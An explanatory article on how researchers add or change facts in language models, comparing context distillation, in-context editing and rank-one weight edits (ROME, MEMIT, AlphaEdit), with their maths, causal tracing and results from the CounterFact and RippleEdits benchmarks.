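# Context Distillation and Rank-One Weight Editing as Ways to Give a Language Model New Facts

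## Three ways to give a model a new fact

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, and whatever it can then state about the world comes either from that training or from the text it has just received. The documents stop at some date. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model whose training text ends before November 2022, which has no specific information about ChatGPT. Knowledge editing means adding or changing such facts without retraining the whole model. Context distillation and rank-one weight editing are two ways to do this, and they work very differently.

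### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. A prompt is the text that the model receives before it produces anything. To write a sentence, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs again. After the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL should assign a high probability to "Seattle".

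Weights are the numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. GPT-2 XL, the model used in much of the early work on editing, has about 1.5 billion of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training documents. After training, the weights normally stay the same for every user, and prompts don't change them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, distinguish parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, from contextual memory, which the model forms from its input on each run.

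Between the prompt and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and each layer then adds two contributions to the vector at each position in the text:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which adds information from the vectors at earlier positions. Attention is the only way one token can affect another. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

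Attention can carry a fact from the prompt to the answer, but a fact that is absent from the prompt has to come from the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that this recall happens mostly in the middle-layer MLPs. In their account, when the model processes the last token of a name, these MLPs add remembered properties of the thing named, and attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues describe the view that attention reads and MLPs store as a commonly held hypothesis, and they warn that the division is not exclusive. Attention also has weights, and MLPs also process the contents of the prompt.

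### A false fact about the Eiffel Tower

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). To test whether a model has the fact, they put the subject and relation into a prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to the object. An edit replaces only the object. The standard example changes (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris) to (Eiffel Tower, is in, Rome).

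Meng and colleagues used false facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, because they wanted a hard test. A model gives a falsehood a low probability at first. If it already found the new statement fairly likely, a small push would be enough to make it say so, and the experiment would show little. But many other facts in the weights fit with the tower being in Paris, and hardly any fit with Rome. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, object that such random replacements create implausible situations, and Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that blatant falsehoods do more collateral damage than true statements about new things. A method could therefore do badly with the tower in Rome and well with the name of a new minister.

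### Supplying the fact

The simplest way, called in-context editing, is to write "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" at the top of the prompt and put the question underneath. It needs no training, and the change lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that a prompt takes up room in a limited context window and uses computing time and memory. These demands are negligible for one sentence, but a hundred thousand new facts require a search system that finds the right sentence for each question and inserts it, which is called retrieval augmentation. Building one may well be worth the trouble, since Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a simple retrieval system did better than every weight-editing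 method they tested, in all their conditions.

Context distillation moves the effect of the sentence into the model's weights. It starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in its prompt and a student without it. Both process the same transfer set, a handful of sentences about the tower, including one that begins "Visitors to the Eiffel Tower often walk on to the". The teacher should put more probability on "Colosseum" as the next word than the student does. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between its probabilities and the teacher's. After training, people use the student alone, without the sentence.

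Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a fact were in its prompt, which differs from training it on the sentence that states the fact. Askell and colleagues, who introduced the method to make a model behave like a helpful assistant, explain the difference with a list of numbers. If the prompt contains 1, 2, … 63, the model predicts 64 next with near certainty. If the model is instead trained on that list, it becomes more likely to produce similar lists, but it won't start its next text with 64.

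Padmanabhan and colleagues applied distillation to new entities in 2023 and knew of no earlier use of it for knowledge editing. For each entity, they sampled five continuations of at most 40 tokens. With the two smaller of their three models, they trained on each continuation five times, for a total of 25 small updates. Their experiments, which each covered many entities, took under four GPU hours each on those two models, of 1.3 and 1.5 billion weights, and up to 30 on the third, of 7 billion. The student takes no more compute to run than the original model. Newer work has gone well beyond one-sentence definitions. Gao and colleagues distil background stories into models of 32 and 70 billion weights, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) applies the method to whole documents.

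A rank-one edit also changes the weights, but by a direct calculation on one matrix. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, takes the second matrix $W$ in the MLP of a single middle layer and adds another matrix to it. The added matrix has a very simple form, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes as a column vector times a row vector, $u \cdot v^T$. A column of three numbers times a row of four gives a table of twelve entries, yet every row of that table is a multiple of the same four numbers. Suppose $k$ is the vector that enters this matrix at the end of the words "Eiffel Tower". The edited matrix then gives

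$$(W + u v^T)\,k = Wk + u\,(v^T k)$$

which is the old output plus a certain amount of $u$. The number $v^T k$ sets that amount. ROME chooses $v$ so that the number is large for the tower and small, as far as possible, for everything else, and chooses $u$ so that the new output leads the later layers to "Rome".

On GPT-2 XL the whole calculation takes about two seconds on one graphics card. It also needs statistics from 100,000 vectors that the model produces while processing Wikipedia text, but these can be reused for every later edit of the same layer. The edited model runs exactly as fast as before. But Ren and colleagues found that methods which edit weights consistently harm a model's core abilities, and that the harm builds up with successive edits. Meng and colleagues presented ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way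 to keep a model up to date. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit refines the update further.

### How researchers measure success

Once the tower is in Rome, some answers should change and others should not.

| Prompt | Right answer after the edit | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome | efficacy |
| The location of the Eiffel Tower is | Rome | paraphrase score |
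| The Louvre is in | Paris | specificity |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | portability |
| Who built the Eiffel Tower? | Gustave Eiffel's company, as before | ripple effect: a fact that must stay |

Efficacy is success on the edited statement itself, the paraphrase score is success on rewordings, and specificity is success on unrelated facts that should not change. Other papers call these properties reliability, generalisation and locality. Some tests are stricter than others. In CounterFact, the collection of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built, an edit passes for efficacy if the new answer, "Rome", becomes more probable than the old one, "Paris". A probability of 2% against 1% is enough, even if some other word is more probable than both. Unedited GPT-2 XL already passes this test in 22.2% of cases. Ren and colleagues require the new answer to be the most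 probable one, so their scores are not directly comparable with CounterFact's.

Specificity in CounterFact covers only neighbouring subjects with the same relation and the same original object. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, these include the Louvre, which is also in Paris. No neighbourhood prompt tests other facts about the tower itself, so an edit could erase the model's knowledge of its builder, height and date of construction and still get a perfect specificity score.

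Propagation is a model's use of a new fact in inferences that nobody stated with it, including loose expectations as well as strict deductions. Padmanabhan and colleagues contrast the bare fact that Rishi Sunak is prime minister with a guess at what he might do tomorrow. Similarly, a model that has learned of the tower's move should expect the ticket sellers to speak Italian. Portability is the part of propagation that is easiest to score. Gao and colleagues define it as the share of correct answers to questions that require the edited fact as an intermediate step. The simplest case is a two-hop question such as "Which country is the tower in?", which requires going from the tower to Rome and then from Rome to Italy. The edit supplies the first step, but the model must rely on its old weights for the second. (Ren and colleagues use "portability" more broadly, to include aliases and reversed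 relations.) High efficacy does not guarantee high portability. Gao and colleagues note that an updated model may name the British prime minister correctly and then fail to name his wife.

Free text can make an edit look better than it is. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* quotes a model after the ROME edit: "The Eiffel Tower is right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy." The model had already written "Rome" before it produced the correct country, so it could get the country from the city in its own context. The basilica is better evidence of propagation because it comes before "Rome". A question that asks for the country immediately doesn't provide this help, so it matters whether an experiment lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

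### Propagation, storage and retrieval

Facts in the prompt are a natural baseline for judging distilled facts, because models are comparatively good at drawing inferences from what is in their prompt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites earlier findings that in-context methods outperform weight edits on both ripple effects and complex reasoning. Distillation trains the student to copy a model that has the fact in its prompt, so the student may learn the inferences along with the fact. In 2023, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that it learned many of them, and more than with other weight-changing methods on most of their tests, but that it still did worse than a model with the fact in its prompt. The baseline is imperfect, since models make poor use of material in the middle of a very long prompt, and a small model may fail to draw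 an inference even when the fact is in its prompt. A fair experiment therefore asks the same model the same questions with no new fact, with the fact in the prompt, and with the fact in the weights.

Even if the student propagated the fact as well as the teacher, the two would still store it differently, because the teacher can attend to the fact in its prompt and the student has no such text. They might also reach "Italy" by different steps. With the fact in the prompt, the model has to get from Rome to Italy when the question comes. The student may not need that step. If a transfer sentence called for the tower's country, the teacher's probabilities already favoured "Italy", and training may have written (Eiffel Tower, country, Italy) into the student's weights as a second fact, separate from the first. Editing the country of Rome afterwards would test this. A model that works through Rome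 should then give the new country, while one that had stored "Italy" as a fact about the tower should still answer "Italy".

It is also risky to infer where a model stores a fact from where a rank-one edit succeeds. Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits in the middle layers as evidence that those layers store facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where causal tests locate a fact and where editing succeeds.

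## ROME: changing one fact with a rank-one edit

ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so Meng and colleagues first needed a reason to choose a particular layer. They used causal tracing, an experiment in which they made a model answer incorrectly and then searched for the internal vector that restored the correct answer.

### Causal tracing

The experiment runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the experimenters save all the model's internal vectors. Before the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which removes much of the information about the subject and makes the correct answer, "Seattle", less probable. On the third run they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they restore the clean vector from the first run and let the model compute everything after that point. The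 vector's indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" on the third run minus its probability on the second.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single clean vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss. This peak at the subject's name was a new finding. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output its answer there.

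The vector at layer 15 is a running sum of what attention and the MLPs have added in the layers below. To separate the two, the experimenters restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. They did this for ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. In another test, they restored a clean vector but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer vectors therefore seem to help only because the middle MLPs process them. These results are averages, and some facts differ. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the important token is "Mitsubishi"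 rather than the last subject token, "Electric".

Meng and colleagues conjectured from these results that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Tracing alone can't confirm this, because it restores vectors, and a vector can carry information from weights elsewhere in the model. So they tried to write a fact into the weights of one layer.

### Choosing the key and the value

Meng and colleagues treat the vector $k$ that enters the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a key, and the output $Wk$ as the value the layer looks up with it. If the columns of $K$ are all the keys the layer has to handle and the columns of $V$ are the right values, then $WK \approx V$. All the facts share the same matrix, so a change made for one can alter the others.

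The key for the Eiffel Tower, $k_*$, is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name. It varies somewhat with the words before the name, so ROME puts short random texts in front of "Eiffel Tower" and averages the resulting keys. Words after the name don't affect the key, because attention doesn't draw on later positions. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was built by" therefore produce the same key at "Tower", and an edit changes the layer's output for both.

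The new value, $v_*$, comes from gradient descent, the same kind of repeated small adjustment that trains a model. Here, though, the weights stay fixed and the procedure adjusts a single vector $z$, which takes the place of the MLP's output at the end of "Eiffel Tower". It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

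where $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place and $P$ gives them without it. The $x_j$ are the random openings, $p$ is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and $p'$ is "The Eiffel Tower is a". The first term makes "Rome" probable. The second keeps the model's description of what kind of thing the tower is close to the original. The procedure takes at most 20 steps.

The second term gives only partial protection. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this kind of error essence drift.

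The objective also doesn't include consequences of the move, such as the tower's new country, though the edited model may still reflect some of them. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed it near Loch Lomond. But this was one of a few samples the researchers picked out, and later tests of ripple effects and two-hop questions provide much better evidence.

### Calculating the new matrix

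ROME now needs a matrix $W'$ that gives $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old keys and values as well as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

Suppose the original $W$ was the best fit without the constraint. It then satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. With the constraint, the solution satisfies $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$, where $\Lambda$ is an unknown column vector (a Lagrange multiplier). Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ gives

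$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T \quad\Rightarrow\quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The constraint determines $\Lambda$. Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the difference between the value that ROME wants and the value that the layer gives now. For $W'k_*$ to equal $v_*$, $\Lambda$ has to be $r$ divided by the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*$. The full update is therefore

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

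The values $V$ no longer appear in the formula, so the edit can be computed without knowing them. It still requires $C$, the sum of $kk^T$ over all the keys (their uncentred covariance, up to a constant), which shows which directions are common among the keys. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the 100,000 Wikipedia vectors, which come from every kind of token, not just names. They can use an average instead of the sum because a constant factor in $C$ cancels between the numerator and denominator.

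Training does not fit $W$ to a list of keys and values by least squares, but ROME's update formula doesn't need that assumption. It also follows if $V$ is defined as the layer's current outputs, $WK$. Of all the matrices that map $k_*$ to $v_*$, ROME's is then the one that changes the outputs for the keys in $K$ least, in total squared distance.

For any other key $k$, the output shifts by

$$W'k - Wk = r\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

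The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for any key orthogonal to it under the inner product defined by $C^{-1}$. Every shift lies along the same vector $r$, so if the edit affects the Louvre, it shifts the Louvre's output in the direction that changed the tower's location from Paris to Rome.

A case with two-number vectors shows this in full. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. Then $r = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, the denominator is 1, and

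$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Share of $r$ added | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar key | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |

The similar key receives 80% of a change intended only for the edited key. Real keys have thousands of entries, so they have far more room to differ. $C$ also helps by shifting the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily and toward those it rarely uses. Suppose the edited key is $(1,1)$ and ordinary text uses the first direction so heavily that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would each receive half of $r$. With the new $C$,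 the first receives a tenth and the second nine tenths.

In real models, facts that should stay the same do seem to change more often when their keys lie close to the edited key. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, after studying five editing methods, including ROME, on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. The finding is a correlation, and they measured closeness by the angle between keys, without the $C^{-1}$ in ROME's formula.

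The edits work in only one direction because the formula ties the new value to the key for the tower's name. A prompt that begins "The most famous landmark in Rome is the" therefore doesn't trigger the new value. Meng and colleagues note that changing both directions takes two edits.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

Applying ROME repeatedly to add facts one at a time soon ruins a model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) edited 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. With ROME, efficacy was 21.0%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With their own method, MEMIT, efficacy was 96.7% and accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%.

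MEMIT puts all the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the corresponding differences $r$ into a matrix $R$, and it calculates one change for the whole batch:

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight that the user chooses, typically 15,000. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new key to give exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimises a total error that includes the error on new facts. A large weight on $C_0$ favours the old facts. For one fact in one layer, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k_*^TC_0^{-1}k_*$. In the two-number case $s$ is 1, so MEMIT would make only half of ROME's change and give $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the edited key.

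MEMIT also spreads the edit over a range of layers identified by causal tracing, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It does this because of an earlier finding that smaller changes to weights do less damage. MEMIT first finds a vector that produces the new answer when inserted at the end of layer 8. It then edits layer 3, aiming to produce a sixth of the necessary change. It runs the model again to measure how much is still missing, edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of that, and continues until it reaches layer 8, which it edits to produce whatever remains.

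MEMIT divides up a change calculated for layer 8, but the same vector may have a different effect when it enters at layer 3 and five more layers process it. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted each layer's share on its own and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. In all three of their models, the last layer's share raised it by nearly 1.0 and the first layer's by less than 0.1. Vectors calculated separately for each layer raised it by nearly 1.0 at every layer.

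Some of this gap is expected, since MEMIT never relies on the first layer's small share alone. Li and colleagues also prove that an upper bound on the error in the weights grows with the distance from the last layer, but they acknowledge that this does not show that the error itself grows. Their practical result is more convincing. Editing only the first and last layers of the range, each with its own calculated vector, improved four existing methods by 35.59% on average.

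### AlphaEdit: protecting other facts

MEMIT works much better when many facts are edited in one large batch than in a long series of separate edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied it to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that specificity fell continuously, as it did with ROME. However, the model edited with MEMIT forgot only a little over a third as many earlier edits. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop this degradation by allowing only changes that have no effect on a set of protected keys.

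Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit finds the directions that these keys don't use, which form the null space of $K_0K_0^T$, and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Within this limit, AlphaEdit fits the new facts while keeping the change small and disturbing earlier edits as little as possible. If $K_p$ holds the keys of the earlier edits, the result is

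$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

The calculation of $P$ happens only once for each edited layer.

In the two-number case, suppose $(0.8, 0.6)$ is a protected key. The only direction perpendicular to it is $(0.6, -0.8)$. Suppose also that the edit must turn $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ exactly, although AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes would prevent this. The new matrix then has rows $(0, 1.33)$ and $(1, -0.33)$. The protected key keeps its output of $(0.8, 0.6)$, but the key $(0,1)$, which ROME left unchanged, now gives $(1.33, -0.33)$. Protecting some keys can therefore cause larger errors for unprotected keys, although real models have many more directions to choose from.

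The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the equation. With 100,000 keys, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. No choice of $P$ can protect the tower's builder or height while changing its location, at least in prompts that begin with the tower's name, because all these facts share the key that the edit targets.

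AlphaEdit nevertheless works much better than MEMIT over long series of edits. After 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, Fang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 94.5%, against 34.6% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same figure for AlphaEdit. They also found that performance held up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that long series of edits harmed both the model's general abilities and its refusal of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families, which they attribute to assumptions about model structure that those families don't meet.

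### Where tracing points and where editing works

All three methods use causal tracing to help choose their layers. To check that choice, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they generalized best to rewordings at layer 18, close to the centre of the MLP effects in the tracing experiment. But both results are averages over many facts, and they can peak at the same layer even if tracing does not predict where to edit any particular fact.

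In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's tracing results predict how well ROME can edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. If tracing showed where a fact is stored, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

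ROME succeeded so often in this experiment that tracing had few failures to predict. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible rise in probability at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of tracing's best results came when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

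Tracing placed many of the facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layers 4 to 9 could change them. Hase and colleagues suggest that this works because every layer adds to the same running vector, so a strong addition at one layer can override what other layers supply. They left this explanation to future work. In the original ROME experiments, the best layer also seemed to depend on the editing method. For comparison with ROME, Meng and colleagues trained a single MLP layer on the new fact in the ordinary way, and found that layer 1 worked best for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J.

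These findings undermine the argument that a layer must store a fact because an edit there succeeds. They also give little reason to use tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. The findings don't refute the tracing results, which concern where the model's vectors carry information about the answer, or count against editing at the last token of the subject, where ROME does better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts on two models of at most 6 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

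ROME can work whether or not the storage hypothesis is right. The calculation needs a key that picks out the Eiffel Tower and a value that makes the later layers produce "Rome", but the edited layer need not have been the source of "Paris".

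## RippleEdits: testing what follows from an edited fact

After an edit, a model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" but still place the tower in France. CounterFact has no prompts that would reveal this inconsistency. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test for it.

RippleEdits treats a model's knowledge as a graph of subject-relation-object triples. The ripple effect of an edit is the set of other triples that the model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The edit's severity is the size of that set. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, because the Colosseum would move too and Romans might speak another language. Giving the musician Prince a new brother would change much less. The full set can be enormous, so RippleEdits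 covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

### Building the edits and questions

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples. Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations and wrote a sentence template for each, such as "The date of birth of … is". They also listed by hand which relations depend on which others. If an edit changes a person's mother, for example, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too, and a logical rule gives the new answers. A program applied these rules to Wikidata to generate the test questions.

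The benchmark has three subsets of edits. The recent subset contains 2,000 true facts from a period of 250 days after July 2022, which the researchers assumed were too new for the models to have seen in training. The random and popular subsets each contain 1,000 false facts. For the random subset, the researchers sorted subjects into ten groups by the number of Wikidata facts about them and sampled from every group, so most of these subjects are obscure. Each popular subject had one of the 1,000 most-viewed Wikipedia pages in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. To make a fact false, they replaced its object with another object of the same relation, so that France might get London as its capital. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome would be a popular edit. (The paper's abstract mentions 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000.)

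Edits come with an average of 19 to 27 questions, depending on the subset. The researchers read 200 questions and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

### The six tests

Five of the six tests fit the Eiffel Tower. The prompts here are illustrations, not items from the benchmark.

| Test | Prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The country where the Eiffel Tower is located is | Italy |
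| Compositionality I | The river that flows through the city of the Eiffel Tower is the | Tiber |
| Compositionality II | The city of the building that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne is | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | La Dame de Fer is in | Rome |
| Relation specificity | The Eiffel Tower was built by | Gustave Eiffel's company, as before |
| Preservation | The sibling of Prince who is not Nicholas Carminowe is | Tyka Nelson, as before |

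Logical generalization covers facts that follow from the logic of a relation. Location is transitive, so if the tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the tower is in Italy. The sibling relation is symmetric, so if an edit gives Prince a new brother, Prince is also that man's brother.

Both compositionality tests use two-hop questions, but the edited fact is the first hop in one and the second in the other. In Compositionality I, the model has to use the edited fact to get from the Eiffel Tower to Rome, then recall something it had already learned about Rome. In Compositionality II, the prompt starts from something else, such as the restaurant inside the tower, and never names the tower. The model has to link the restaurant to the Eiffel Tower before it can apply the new fact.

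Subject aliasing checks that the edit also works for other names of the same thing, such as the tower's French nickname. Relation specificity checks the other facts about the tower, which CounterFact doesn't test. Preservation applies only to relations where a subject can have several objects, so it doesn't apply to the tower's city. For example, after an edit that gives Prince a brother named Nicholas Carminowe, the model should still list Tyka Nelson as his sister.

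RippleEdits does not test rewordings of the edited fact or unrelated subjects such as the Louvre. Cohen and colleagues intended it to supplement the older benchmarks, which already test both. It also leaves out distant facts. For example, it has no question to check that an edit to the capital of France leaves the model's answer about the population of Poland unchanged.

### Weight edits against a sentence in the prompt

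Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND. MEND trains a separate network to turn the ordinary training gradient for a new fact into a more local change to the weights. They compared these methods with in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt. For the tower, the prompt would be "Imagine that Rome would have been the city of the Eiffel Tower", followed by the question. They used "Imagine that" because a false statement can contradict what the model's weights contain.

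The model then generated up to 20 tokens, and its answer counted as correct if an accepted name for the right object appeared anywhere in them. This rule is lenient, since an answer that mentioned both France and Italy could pass when only one was right.

The researchers report ROME on four models, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEND on GPT-2 XL alone. They left out in-context results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits were testable with them. The direct comparison is therefore between in-context editing and ROME, on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and Meta's first LLaMA (7 billion). They also tested in-context editing on GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI has not released. These are the average percentages over the six tests:

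| Model | Method | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 71.4 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | in-context editing | 69.9 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA | ROME | 60.8 | 48.7 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA | in-context editing | 82.8 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-3 | in-context editing | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

Averaged over the subsets, in-context editing scored about 12 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. Both methods scored above 93% on subject aliasing in every case, which narrowed the average gap, but the differences on some other subsets were larger. For LLaMA on the popular edits, in-context editing scored 57.2% on logical generalization, against 22.0% for ROME. The scores were 85.1% and 37.4% on Compositionality I, and 67.6% and 16.2% on Compositionality II.

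ROME also damaged other facts about the edited subject. On the same popular edits, it scored 20.6% on relation specificity, while in-context editing scored 78.0%. This damage is expected, because questions about the tower's location and its builder share a key in ROME.

The results for GPT-NeoX are less clear. In-context editing scored slightly lower than ROME on Compositionality II in all three subsets. On Compositionality I, in-context editing scored 90.0% for the random edits and 92.4% for the popular ones, but 29.0% for the recent ones, where ROME scored 54.3%. So a small model with the fact in its prompt can still fail to answer a two-hop question, even when the fact is true and there is probably no old answer to override.

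MEMIT did about as well as ROME on the two models where both were tested. On GPT-2 XL, MEND did better than either on logical generalization but worse on compositionality. Averaged over the three subsets, it scored 39.1% on logical generalization, against 26.5% for ROME and 29.0% for MEMIT. On the two compositionality tests, it scored only 17.0% and 13.6%, while ROME and MEMIT scored between 35% and 40%.

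Logical generalization was much harder for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random edits and 5.5% for edits to popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this reflects severity, since a well-known subject has many more related facts. In Wikidata, popular subjects have 115 facts on average, and random ones have 13.

ROME scored higher on larger models, but most of the gain came with the largest, GPT-NeoX. Its scores average 50.6% over the three subsets for GPT-2 XL, 51.6% for GPT-J, 53.0% for LLaMA and 63.1% for GPT-NeoX. LLaMA with the fact in its prompt scored higher than all of these, at 82.2%.

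### What wrong answers look like

A model that fails to place the tower in Italy may still answer "France", as if the edit had no effect. It may instead abstain, with a phrase like "unknown" or "a mystery", or produce noise, such as another wrong country or unrelated text. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures into these categories for each combination of model and method.

| Model | Method | No effect | Abstaining | Noise |
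|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 XL | in-context editing | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | in-context editing | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | in-context editing | 11% | 71% | 18% |

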